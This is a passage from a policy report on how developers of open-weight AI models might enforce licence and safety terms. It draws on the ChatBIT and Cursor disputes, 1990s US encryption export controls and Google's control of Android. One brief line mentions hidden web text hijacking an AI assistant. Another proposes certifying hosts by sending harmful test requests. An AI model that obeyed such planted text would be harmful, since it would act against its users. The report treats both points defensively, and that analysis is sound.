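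This breach was unusually easy to detect because the researchers had published a paper about it under their own names. Meta could have identified the institutions and pointed to a specific clause, but it had no court with power over the Chinese army and no remedy that would have made a difference. Terminating the licence would not have stopped ChatBIT from running. Outsiders learned of the project only because the researchers wrote about it, so the case does not show how many similar projects were never disclosed.

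### Cursor and the missing name

A dispute arose in March 2026 after Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi, and a user soon found a technical identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5. The licence for K2.5 required products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name, including products based on altered versions. Press reports put Cursor's revenue at about $2 billion a year, or roughly $170 million a month.

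Moonshot employees at first publicly questioned whether Cursor had complied with the licence. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from an open model and trained it much further, and one of its founders said it should have credited Kimi from the start. The dispute did not go to court, and Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post from Moonshot's official account, which said Cursor had used the model through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

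Cursor was easier to hold to account than the ChatBIT researchers because it sells a product that anyone can inspect, and it depends on the goodwill of programmers. It also had a commercial link to Moonshot through Fireworks. But the dispute is weak evidence that licences work. Moonshot cited the partnership to explain why the use was legitimate, so nobody tested whether the display clause was binding. K3's licence, which came out four months later, exempts customers of certified hosts from displaying the name, so a company in Cursor's position would not have to display it if its host were certified.

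### Who would sue, and where?

Normally, only the developer can sue to enforce a licence. If an attacker uses Moonshot's model and a hospital loses its records, the hospital is not a party to the licence, even if the licence clearly bans such attacks. The developer may also have reasons not to sue. Henderson and Lemley point out that AI companies train their models on material scraped from websites, perhaps sometimes in breach of those sites' terms. If a company won a ruling that enforced terms of use strictly, website owners might use that ruling to win a case against it.

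National rivalry adds to these problems. Llama's licence applies California law and sends disputes to California courts. If Meta had sued the Academy of Military Science there, the academy could have claimed immunity as part of a foreign state. Even if Meta had won, it would have needed a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. China and the United States have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Chinese courts sometimes enforce American ones anyway, but they can refuse on grounds of sovereignty, security or public interest, and a ruling against an army research institute would be an obvious candidate for refusal.

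Moonshot would have an easier time against an American host. A Chinese company can sue in an American court, and the host has money and servers within that court's reach. Moonshot could ask for the fee the host should have paid, based on its agreements with other hosts, and for an order to stop selling K3. But a host that had signed nothing could argue, perhaps successfully, that the weights have no copyright and that it never agreed to the licence. Wanting access to Moonshot's next model probably influences hosts' willingness to sign as much as the strength of its legal case does.

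CEPA's Hays says disputes over Chinese licences would go to Chinese courts, and he suggests Singapore, London or Hong Kong as more neutral places to settle them. K3's public licence doesn't specify a court or governing law, so the two sides could first spend months arguing over which court should hear the case. A signed agreement could avoid this by sending disputes to arbitration. China and the United States both belong to the New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. Arbitration would help with hosts but not with anonymous users, who have not agreed to it.

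### Could the payment clause carry safety terms?

Moonshot's host clause works where a general ban on harm fails because it applies to a few companies that advertise what they sell. Moonshot can find an unlicensed host by looking at a price list. It also has a reason to act, because it loses a calculable sum when a host does not pay, whereas a cyberattack that uses its model costs it little directly.

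The same clause could support safety duties, because it requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement and does not limit what that agreement may contain. Moonshot could require a host to screen users, report incidents, switch to corrected weights within a set time and let an auditor check its work. If the host breached these terms, Moonshot could end the agreement and withdraw its support, which would put the host's business at risk.

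Such a contract would be easier to enforce than a notice attached to a download. In the *Bright Data* case, Judge Alsup objected to standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people and said the case did not involve a negotiated contract between sophisticated companies. A host that had signed a contract would also struggle to deny agreeing to it.

Open-source licences have led to similar duties before. The Free Software Foundation, a non-profit that owns the copyright in widely used programs, sued Cisco in 2008 over code in its Linksys routers. Under the settlement, Cisco gave money to the foundation and appointed someone to supervise Linksys's compliance and report to the foundation regularly. These reports gave an outside body a continuing view of a large company's behaviour, which is roughly what an incident-reporting duty would need. But Moonshot may lack the foundation's clear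 copyright in code written by people, and its mission, which gave it reasons other than money to enforce the licence.

Legislation can give developers a reason to enforce their licences. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of certain AI systems to put hidden markers in generated content and to oblige licensees to keep the marking function. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much with open models, since developers have little incentive to look for breaches. The approach is more promising for hosts than for private users, because a regulator can ask a cloud company whether the function still works. The licensee's duty to stop also comes from the Act itself, so it does not depend on whether anyone owns the weights.

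Even a well-enforced host agreement would leave large gaps. A criminal group that runs K3 on its own machines for its own purposes counts as an internal user under Moonshot's definition and needs no agreement. The clause also exempts hosts with less than $20 million in revenue. Moonshot could lower the limit, but it would then have to find and supervise many more companies for very little money. A large host could also avoid the safety terms by offering DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5.2 instead.

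## What happened when the United States tried to control published encryption?

A government can impose duties on people who never agreed to a licence. In the 1990s the United States tried this with encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, but programmers had begun to publish strong encryption for anyone to copy.

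The State Department classed encryption software as a munition, on the same list as tanks and military radar, and exporting anything on the list required a licence. In practice, approval depended largely on the length of the key. A key is a number, and an attacker who can find no flaw in a program has to try the possible keys one by one. By the mid-1990s companies could usually get approval to export products with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possibilities. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work to guess, and guessing a 128-bit key was far beyond any computer. Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 a researcher in France broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days.

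### PGP and the investigation of Phil Zimmermann

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that let ordinary people strongly encrypt their email. Others posted it on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad. In 1993 the US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation into whether this amounted to exporting a munition without a licence.

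It was unclear whether putting a program on an American computer that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it. No court answered the question in Zimmermann's case, because prosecutors closed the investigation in January 1996 without charging him or explaining the decision. PGP had continued to spread during the investigation.

Three of the four conditions for enforcement held here. Zimmermann had put his name on the program, he lived in the United States, and anyone could see that PGP was online. But a conviction would not have recalled the copies already distributed. It could only have discouraged other programmers from doing the same, and the investigation alone may have had some of that effect.

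### Karn's book and diskette

In February 1994, an engineer named Philip Karn tested the rules by asking the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. The book prints the source code of several encryption programs, which is the form of a program that people write and read. The department said its controls did not cover the book. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department said it was a munition.

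Karn sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey held that the arms export statute barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the munitions list. He could still hear Karn's constitutional claims, and he assumed, without deciding, that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. But he upheld the control because the government was concerned with what the software did rather than with any idea in it, had an important interest in intercepting foreign messages, and had left people other ways to share the information.

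Karn argued that the controls achieved nothing because foreigners could already get the same programs online. Judge Richey refused to consider this argument because the President had decided that the spread of encryption would harm the country, and Richey thought judges should not second-guess foreign policy decisions. He also found it rational to treat the book and the diskette differently, since Karn conceded that the printed code took more time and effort to use. In 1997 volunteers in Europe did that extra work for PGP, scanning a new version from printed books that its publisher had legally exported.

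The appeals court never decided whether Richey's ruling was correct. While the appeal was pending, the President moved encryption to a different set of regulations, and the statute behind the new regulations did not bar judicial review. The court sent the case back in January 1997 without deciding the constitutional questions, according to the government's later brief, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*.

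### The published exclusion, and why encryption fell outside it

President Clinton ordered the move in November 1996. It put most non-military encryption under the Commerce Department, which regulates goods with both civilian and military uses. Two of his stated reasons were the growing use of encryption to protect private data and the importance of the encryption market to the American economy (Clinton, 1996, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

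Commerce's rules were much more generous for most software. Under the published exclusion, the Export Administration Regulations do not cover technology or software that someone has made available to the public without restricting its further spread, as defined in section 734.7. An engineer who posts a free program for designing bridges on an open website needs no licence, even if an engineer in a hostile country downloads it. A licence would accomplish little, since the government cannot control who downloads a public file.

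Clinton's order kept the exclusion from applying to encryption. Otherwise, Karn could have posted his diskette's contents the next day. The White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) stated that the government had to control encryption software for its "functional capacity" rather than for any information it might convey. Commerce therefore treated the software like a machine. In its brief in Karn's case, the government defended this by pointing out that a compiler can turn source code into a working program within seconds.

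Commerce's new rules also settled whether posting encryption software online was an export, which Zimmermann's case had left open. It counted as one unless the publisher took adequate steps to keep foreigners from downloading the software. Printed code remained exempt, although the government reserved the right to control print that a machine could easily scan.

The order also excluded encryption from the foreign availability procedure, which let exporters of other goods ask Commerce to lift a control if buyers could get something comparable abroad. Clinton had determined that American encryption exports could do harm even where similar foreign products existed, and that discussing the evidence in public would reveal secrets.

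Officials also used export permission to influence how companies designed their products. For two years, a company could export 56-bit encryption if it committed to developing "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain a user's key through a third party. This is the closest encryption policy came to a safety condition on release. The condition affected only companies that needed export permission, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a product that American police could decrypt. The administration dropped the condition for 56-bit products in 1998.

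### Bernstein and Junger: is source code speech?

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption method whose source code took up fewer than four printed pages. He asked the State Department whether he could publish the code, a paper about it and instructions in English. The department said he would need a licence for all three, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper. Bernstein sued in 1995.

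Bernstein won repeatedly in the trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), she held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that requires people to get official permission before they speak. She reached the same conclusion about the new regulations after encryption controls moved to the Commerce Department.

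A panel of three appeal judges agreed by two votes to one in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that source code can also run a computer, but she did not think this removed its protection. The licensing system then failed on its details:

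- Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and nothing more specific limited their discretion.
- They had 90 days to decide, but could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline.
- A disappointed applicant could not go to court.

Fletcher stressed that the decision was narrow. She did not hold that all software is expressive, and she expressed no view on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs directly. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he thought most people export source code to give others a working tool. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules only as they applied to him, not as invalid for everyone.

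This famous opinion is no longer law. The Justice Department asked for a rehearing in June 1999. On 30 September the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The larger group never ruled. Commerce changed its regulations first, the case returned to the trial court, and a later round ended in 2003 without a decision on the new rules.

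Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code, but would need a licence to export it electronically. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, finding that encryption source code was too functional to receive First Amendment protection.

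The Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed this ruling in April 2000, in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000). It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared source code to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people cannot. The court did not hold that the export controls were unlawful. The government could still restrict this kind of speech if it proved that the harm was real and that the restriction would directly reduce it. Nobody had established either point, and the rules had just changed, so the court sent the case back.

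Junger's is therefore the only appeal ruling from these three cases that still stands. It supports the claim that code can be speech and the government can still regulate it, which is narrower than the claim people often make for it. An appeals court in New York accepted both points in 2001 when it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

### The January 2000 rule, and one project's paperwork

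The Commerce Department stopped requiring export licenses for most published encryption source code on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let anyone post such code without a review if they emailed the government the code's web address, or sent a copy, by the time they posted it. This applied only to publicly available code whose publisher did not require royalties from people who sold products made with it. A separate provision allowed the release of code that did carry royalties, with the same kind of notice. An October 2000 rule extended the treatment to free object code compiled from the published source.

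For example, a small project called Magicsplat distributes a free Windows version of the programming language Tcl. The encryption rules applied because the package includes OpenSSL, a widely used library that encrypts internet connections, even though Magicsplat had not written it. Magicsplat's *Export Controls (EAR) on Open Source Software* reproduces the notice that its developer, Ashok Nadkarni, sent to the government. The notice gives his name, the product's name, the download address, the official category for encryption software, and a list of the components that perform encryption, with links to their source code. He did not have to explain who would use the package or wait for an answer.

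The table compares the position of a package like this at three dates.

| | 1997 | End of 2000 | Since March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the project post its source code for the world? | Only with a licence | Yes, without review | Yes |
| What does it send the government? | A licence application, which several departments may review | A web address or a copy, by the time of posting | Nothing, if the encryption is standard |
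| Can it post a free compiled version? | Only with a licence | Yes, if the source code qualifies | Yes, if the source code qualifies |
| Do the export regulations still apply to the posted code? | Yes | Yes, with a lighter set of duties | No |

In 2021 the bureau, by then renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security, ended the email requirement for most projects. Its *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) kept the requirement only for "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means methods, such as a secret or home-made cipher, that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published. Under the Linux Foundation's guidance, a developer now checks whether the source code is public and whether the encryption is standard. Magicsplat would pass both tests with OpenSSL. The law firm Goodwin (2021) called the change "a subtle but important win for free speech", though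 by then the duty had become a formality for most developers.

The exclusion for published material now covers almost all open-source encryption. Section 734.7 still singles out encryption software, but section 742.15 releases the published source code.

### What control survived

In the email notice, publishers told officials what was available and where to find it. The bureau estimated that the notice took five minutes to prepare. A copy went to an office at Fort Meade, the home of the National Security Agency. Publishers could send the notice at the moment they posted a program, so officials had no chance to stop its release. They could only study the program and perhaps look for weaknesses in it.

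The 2000 rule also prohibited anyone from knowingly sending the code to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. Posting it on an open website did not break this rule, even though people in Iran could download it, because the bureau said that posting alone would not count as knowledge of a prohibited export. The ban therefore applied only when the sender chose the recipient, for example by emailing the code to a customer in Iran. The regulations no longer cover published source code, so the ban no longer applies to it, although separate sanctions laws may.

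The government kept much more control over commercial products. Under the 2000 rule, a company needed a government review before it could export most of them, and often needed a licence to sell to a foreign government. For some downloads, it had to check whether the request came from a government network and have the recipient confirm that the software was not for government use. Internet and telecoms companies could use any encryption to serve the general public, but needed a licence to use the stronger, non-retail products to provide services specifically to a foreign government. Later rules relaxed many of these duties, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception ENC* still requires companies to submit items such as network penetration tools for classification and to report sales twice a year.

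Companies have good reason to comply. In 2014 Wind River Systems, a software company that Intel then owned, agreed to pay $750,000 for exporting encryption software to customers in China, Russia and elsewhere without the required licences. Wind River had reported the sales itself. A company may report its own violations to protect its export business, but an anonymous person sharing a file has no such reason to come forward.

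### Why the controls gave way

Foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves. OpenSSL grew out of SSLeay, a library that two programmers in Australia published in the mid-1990s, so an American export ban could not keep that code from the rest of the world. But foreign availability alone did not end the controls. Karn raised this argument in court and lost, and Clinton conceded in his order that foreign products might exist but kept the controls anyway.

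Foreign competition made the export controls expensive for American companies. If a bank in Frankfurt could buy 128-bit encryption from a European company, the controls lost an American company the sale and did nothing for American intelligence. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration promised to keep American exporters from losing out if the European Union freed its own trade in encryption. The EU did so that year, and the U.S. Department of Commerce (2000) matched the change in October. The bureau's list of commenters on the January rule included IBM, Microsoft, Hewlett-Packard, Sun and Citigroup, and a common demand was that the United States match whatever the EU did. By 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had also co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

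The effect of the lawsuits is harder to judge. The White House announced its new policy in September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory on appeal, but the policy it announced mainly concerned commercial products. The January rule went further on source code, the subject of the suits by Karn, Bernstein and Junger, and it came while the government faced a rehearing it might lose. This timing suggests that the litigation influenced how the government treated published code. In its explanation, the bureau mentioned the open-source approach to software development but not the lawsuits.

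The government still had legal options. It had won against Karn, and the Bernstein panel had objected mostly to procedure. Commerce could have tried to defend a narrower licensing system with firm deadlines, clear criteria and appeals to a judge. Instead, it chose to stop requiring licenses for this code. Commercial cost probably mattered most overall, and it was so high mainly because encryption was available abroad. The lawsuits probably mattered most for academics and volunteers, who had no sales to lose and much less influence in Washington than IBM.

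In 2011 the bureau released more published object code from control, with simpler reasoning. Visual Compliance quotes the bureau's explanation that software, once public, is "available for download by any end user without restriction". Karn had made much the same argument about his diskette.

### How far does the comparison hold for model weights?

Model weights, like encryption software, are files that can be copied perfectly at almost no cost, and this was the feature of encryption software that caused the most trouble. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that it would also make controls on open models porous, because foreign users could go through intermediaries or steal the files. Developers would also have to check who was downloading a model, which would end open access. The encryption rules had both problems. In 1997, a publisher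 could avoid needing a licence only by keeping foreigners away from the download page, which meant it was no longer publishing to the world.

The harms from AI models differ from those of encryption, though. Encryption mainly protects its user, and the American government objected because it also protected spies and criminals. A strong model can help someone defend a network or attack one. The Bernstein panel could point to the privacy that everyone gains from encryption, but a government restricting a model that helps people build weapons could point to possible victims. That government would have a stronger reason to act, but a published file would be no easier to control.

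Encryption software was also easy to write. Bernstein needed fewer than four pages for Snuffle, and a competent programmer abroad could produce something similar from a published description. Few organisations can train a model like K3, so restricting those developers before release could delay the spread of a new ability, which was never realistic for encryption. The delay might be short because open models follow closed ones closely, and one country's restriction does not bind developers in another.

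American law now gives this point more weight than Clinton's order did. Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that a 2018 statute requires officials who want to control an emerging technology to consider its development abroad and whether the control would work. Cremean thinks many controls on AI software would fail this test.

The speech argument is weaker for weights because it depended on people being able to read source code. Karn's code fitted in a book, but K3's weights would fill 2.8 billion pages at 1,000 numbers to a page, and nobody could learn much by reading them. They look more like object code, which the Bernstein panel declined to rule on. No appeals court has yet decided whether weights are protected speech, so the courts may help developers of open models less than they helped Bernstein and Junger.

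PGP ran on a home computer, but most people who use K3 depend on a host. Controls like those that survived for encryption products and services could therefore cover a larger share of K3's use. The old rule requiring a licence to provide certain encrypted services to foreign governments is a rough precedent, because it regulated what a company did for its customers and not who possessed the software. A similar rule would do little about small models that run on a laptop, which are much closer to PGP.

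The government could easily require developers of open models to send a notice like the one in the 2000 rule, and the notice could include test results as well as a web address. Its timing would matter more than it did for encryption. If developers could send the notice on the day of release, officials could warn hosts and network defenders about a dangerous ability, but it would be too late to ask the developer to fix the model before release or delay the release.

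## How did Google keep control over Android after publishing its code?

Encryption controls lasted longest on products and services that companies sold. Google similarly kept control of Android, which ran about 80% of the world's smartphones in 2018, through apps it had never made open. Anyone may copy and change Android's published code. But because most large phone makers needed the Play Store and Google's other apps, for years they could not sell a changed version without risking the rest of their phone business.

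### Open code, closed apps

Google bought the start-up behind Android in 2005 and released the code in 2008 under the Apache licence, an open-source licence. A manufacturer can use, alter and sell the software without paying Google or asking permission. Programmers call an altered version that is developed separately a fork. The public code, known as the Android Open Source Project, covers the basic features of an operating system. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026), this code does not include Google's own apps and services, so a manufacturer that wants those has to sign a contract.

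The closed part of Android grew over time. In September 2012 Google introduced Google Play services, an app that runs in the background and supplies functions such as sign-in and maps to other apps. *Google Play services* (2013) describes how this brought new features to every compatible phone running Android 2.2, by then an old version, or later. Owners of older phones no longer had to wait for the manufacturer to update the whole operating system to get these features. But an app that used these functions would not work properly on a phone that had only the open code.

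The gap between Android's open code and Google's closed interfaces kept widening from 2011 to 2018, which Google did not dispute in court. A manufacturer could still use the free code, but each year it would have had to find substitutes for more missing functions.

### The test, the name and the contracts

Google publishes the Compatibility Definition, a long document that lists the hardware and software an Android device must have. It also publishes a free conformance test, the Compatibility Test Suite, which manufacturers run themselves. Manufacturers can still use the code in a device that fails the test, but according to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Compatibility program overview*, a device that meets the definition and passes the test also becomes eligible for the Play Store, Google's other apps and the Android trademark.

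The Apache licence covers Android's code but not its name, so the trademark alone gives Google some control. Google can stop a company from selling an incompatible phone as an "Android" phone, but the company could sell the same phone under another name.

Google's contracts went much further than the test or the trademark. European regulators examined three kinds:

- Under an anti-fragmentation agreement, a manufacturer promised not to sell any device running a version of Android that failed Google's compatibility rules. The promise covered its whole range, including phones without a single Google app.
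- Under a distribution agreement, a manufacturer got the Play Store if it also pre-installed Google Search and, from August 2012, the Chrome browser.
- Under a revenue share agreement, Google paid a manufacturer or mobile network part of its advertising income for not pre-installing a rival search service.

Google linked the contracts. Wolters Kluwer's *AG Opinion in Google Android* explains that a company needed a distribution agreement to get the revenue share, and had to accept the anti-fragmentation terms to get a distribution agreement. For example, a manufacturer that sold 20 models with the Play Store would have broken its contract by selling one more with a fork of Android. The Apache licence allowed the fork, but the manufacturer had given up that right to get the Play Store on the other 20.

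### Acer's cancelled phone

The Taiwanese computer maker Acer was due to launch a smartphone running Alibaba's Aliyun operating system in Shanghai on 13 September 2012, but abruptly cancelled the event. According to *Acer-Aliyun Phone Launch Delayed After Google Pressure (Updated)*, published on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, Google had threatened to cancel Acer's licence to use Android on its other phones. About 90% of Acer's phones ran Android.

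Google and Alibaba disagreed about whether Aliyun was a version of Android. The Next Web (2012) reported that Andy Rubin, Google's Android chief, argued it was an incomplete version because it used Android's runtime, the part that runs apps. Alibaba replied that both systems were built on open-source Linux, and that running some Android apps did not make Aliyun a version of Android. Google also pointed out that Acer belonged to the Open Handset Alliance, a group of companies formed around Android, whose members had all promised not to ship incompatible versions.

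The day after the cancelled launch, Google (2012) published a post on the importance of compatibility that still described Android as "freely available to anyone wishing to use it". This was true of the code, which Google could not take back from Acer. But Google could withhold the apps Acer needed to sell its other phones.

All four conditions for enforcement were met. Acer was a known company with an existing agreement, and it had announced the breach at a press event. Google could impose the penalty itself, without going to court. The penalty worked without recalling any code, because Google could withhold something else that Acer still needed.

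Alibaba had made no such promise and carried on with Aliyun, but it had lost its best-known manufacturing partner.

### Amazon's Fire devices

This kind of control works only on companies that want Google's apps. Amazon did not want them on its Fire tablets, so Google had nothing to withhold from it. Amazon has sold these tablets since 2011 and builds them on Fire OS, a fork of Android with Amazon's own app store in place of Google's.

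When Amazon looked for other companies to make Fire OS devices, six of the largest manufacturers refused, saying this would clearly breach their anti-fragmentation agreements with Google. Google argued in court that Fire OS failed commercially for other reasons, including the lack of the Play Store. The judges accepted that other reasons were possible, but found that the agreements had still prevented Amazon from gaining those six manufacturers as customers.

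A company with its own content, shop and devices could therefore ignore Google's terms. Few phone makers had all of these.

### Huawei loses Google but keeps the code

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei to the Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to supply it. Fortune (2019) reported that Google would stop providing Huawei with its apps and direct Android updates, but that Huawei could keep using the open-source system. Huawei would still get security fixes through the public code, but later. The export rules didn't cover that code because they exclude published software.

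Huawei had lost the closed part of Android but kept the open part. This makes the case a natural experiment, in which events changed one factor roughly as a researcher might have done on purpose.

The loss affected Huawei's new models, while a temporary licence let Google keep supporting phones already released. Google's legal director for Android, Tristan Ostrowski, wrote in early 2020 that the restrictions barred Google from working with Huawei on new models or providing apps for them, according to Capacity Media. Some owners copied the apps onto their phones from unofficial sources. Google warned that the copied apps would not work reliably because it did not allow its services to run on uncertified devices, as quoted in TechRadar's *Google officially warns Huawei device owners not to sideload its apps*.

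In the first quarter of 2019, before the listing, Huawei shipped 59.1 million phones, 50.3% more than a year earlier, according to another report by Fortune (2019). The analyst Patrick Moorhead told the magazine that most of this growth was outside China and that losing Google's store and services "would cripple it".

Huawei shipped 55.8 million phones in the second quarter of 2020, 5% fewer than a year earlier, according to the market research firm Canalys. Its shipments fell by 27% abroad and rose by 8% in China, which implies a drop from about 22 million phones to 16 million abroad and a rise from about 37 million to 40 million in China. Google's app store does not operate in mainland China, so buyers there did not lose a service they had been using.

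The pandemic had reached Huawei's foreign markets by then, so it may account for some of the fall abroad. Samsung's worldwide shipments fell by 30% in the same quarter, even though it still had all of Google's services. But there were signs of damage that the pandemic does not explain. An NDTV report on 2019 sales found that losing Google had already hurt Huawei's business overseas, while patriotic buying had helped it in China. Canalys also noted that Huawei's partners in Europe were stocking fewer of its models and bringing in other brands to reduce their risk.

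Huawei's later collapse had a different cause. From September 2020, American rules also stopped foreign chipmakers that used American technology from supplying Huawei without a licence. Huawei had stockpiled components, but S&P Global (2021) reports that it ran out of critical ones towards the end of 2020.

The effect of the chip rules is easiest to see in China, where Google's services made no difference. Huawei's shipments there fell 44%, from 33.3 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 18.8 million a year later, according to Canalys' *China smartphone market declines 11% in 2020*. Huawei's sale of its Honor brand in November 2020 does not explain the fall, because both figures include Honor. Weak demand does not explain it either, since Huawei's rival Oppo sold more phones than a year before. IDC put the quarter's drop at 34.5% and found that Huawei still led the Chinese market for the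 year with 125 million phones, according to CnTechPost's *Huawei ships 125 million phones in China in 2020, IDC says* (2021).

Huawei therefore lost foreign customers when it lost access to Google, though nobody can say exactly how many. The loss did no visible harm in China, its strongest market. The chip rules reduced its sales even there, because free code can't replace missing processors.

### The path to HarmonyOS

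By August 2019 Huawei had confirmed that it was developing its own operating system, HarmonyOS, but Which? (2019) noted that the company had not yet made clear whether it would adapt the system for smartphones. Huawei used it in televisions first. Meanwhile, its new phones ran the open Android code with Huawei Mobile Services, its replacement for Google's closed layer.

Huawei began moving its phones to HarmonyOS in June 2021. The early phone versions still ran Android apps, which gave Huawei time to persuade developers to write for the new system. In October 2024 it released a version that doesn't run them. Huawei took five years to build a replacement for Android, and Android's open code kept its phones usable in the meantime.

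After the cut-off, Huawei executive Fred Wangfei said the company would not return to Google's services even if Washington lifted the ban, because nobody could guarantee there would not be another, NDTV reported. Withholding a service may work once, but it also gives that customer, and others who are watching, a reason to build an alternative.

### How European law limited the contracts

In March 2013 FairSearch, an association of technology companies, complained to the European Commission about Google's practices on mobile devices. In July 2018 the Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition rules, found that Google had abused its dominant position through the contracts. It fined Google €4.34 billion and gave it 90 days to stop.

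Google challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. In September 2022 the court upheld most of it but cut the fine by about 5%, to €4.125 billion, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court largely confirms the Commission's decision* (2022). The court rejected the finding about revenue share agreements that covered a manufacturer's whole agreed range of phones, because the Commission had made errors in its assessment and denied Google a proper hearing on the point. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's final appeal and left the reduced fine in place, according to its press release *Google Android* (2026).

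The judgments leave Google a good deal of control. The Commission never disputed that Google could require compatibility on phones that carry its apps. The abuse was extending that requirement to the same manufacturer's phones without those apps. The courts treated Google's refusal to share its closed interfaces with incompatible forks as part of the background that made the contracts so effective, not as a separate abuse.

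Google defended the wider restriction on several grounds, and the General Court rejected them all:

- Google feared that incompatible versions would splinter Android and threaten its survival. The court replied that Android was by far the stronger system and that this risk could not justify shutting forks out of the market altogether.
- It also wanted to protect its reputation from bad forks. The court thought it could have done this by banning the names "Google" and "Android" on incompatible phones, which would have restricted competition less. Google had not shown in any detail why that would fail.
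- Google objected to rivals profiting from technology it had paid for. In the court's view, this came with the choice to publish the code.

The Court of Justice did not re-examine these points, since it hears appeals only on questions of law. But it confirmed that the Commission need not always model what would have happened without the contracts. In *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, the lawyers Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026) expect the ruling to make abuse cases easier to bring.

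These competition rules apply to dominant companies, and no developer of open models has anything like Google's position in phones. The Android case suggests that a dominant developer could probably require a host to screen requests to the models the developer supplies under contract. It would have more trouble also requiring the host to drop every altered version of its older, freely published models. It could defend this restriction by proving that it is necessary. Google's worries about its brand did not persuade the court, but evidence of serious harm from the altered versions might. The developer would still have to explain why a milder measure, such as refusing the use of its name, was not enough.

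Two weeks after the ruling, the EU moved to open the closed layer itself when the Commission ordered Google to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android features as its own. The changes are due to reach users from July 2027. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that the order is based on the Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest platforms, and includes safeguards for privacy and security. Under that law, the Commission did not first have to prove an abuse. If a company relied on a closed layer to enforce safety terms, regulators could therefore require it to share that layer, though they may let it keep reasonable security conditions.

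### What could play the part of Google's services for an open model?

A developer such as Moonshot would need something that users of its free model still want from it. That could be updates, hosted tools, certification or the next model, which customers may already depend on.

**Updates.** Phone owners want security updates because they protect against attackers. Businesses would want some model updates for the same reason, such as a fix that stops hidden text on a web page from hijacking an AI assistant. But an attacker with a private copy of K3 has no use for an update that makes the model refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks, so withholding safety updates puts pressure only on careful users.

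**Hosted tools.** Many AI products let a model search the web, run code or work through a company's documents. Moonshot could run such tools on its own servers and offer them only to hosts that screen for misuse. This is the closest match to Google Play services, since Moonshot could cut off access at any time. But other companies sell search and code-running services that work with almost any model, so a host could replace Moonshot's tools far more easily than Huawei could replace the Play Store. Moonshot would have more power over hosts if it trained its models to work much better with its own tools than with anyone else's.

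**Certification.** In 2025 Moonshot published a conformance test of its own, the K2 Vendor Verifier, which checks whether other companies' hosted copies of Kimi K2 use outside tools as accurately as Moonshot's service does. Customers care about this because a host can save money by running a compressed, less accurate copy. K3's licence already provides for certified hosts, so Moonshot could add a safety test that sends each host harmful requests and counts how many it blocks. A host that failed would lose its certificate and perhaps some business customers.

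Nobody had to pass Google's compatibility test until Google made passing it a condition for offering the Play Store. A safety certificate would have the same weakness, because a host would lose little by going without one unless governments or large buyers insisted on it.

Even with all these services, a downloaded model would depend on its developer less than an Android phone depends on Google. Most people buy a phone to run apps from thousands of other companies, and many of those apps use Google's servers while they run, so Google could refuse to serve an uncertified Huawei phone. A private copy of K3 never has to contact Moonshot. Software that uses a model also mostly exchanges text with it in formats that many rival models share, which helps explain why DoorDash could switch most of its models so quickly.

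A developer could make its model depend more on closed services, for example by leaving a skill out of the published weights and supplying it from its own servers. But many foreign governments and companies choose open weights to avoid the kind of cut-off Huawei experienced with Google. A closed service that let Moonshot enforce safety terms on a foreign ministry would also give Moonshot, or Beijing, leverage for other purposes, so the ministry might well choose a rival model that works without one.

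## Who controls RISC-V, an open chip standard used by rival countries?

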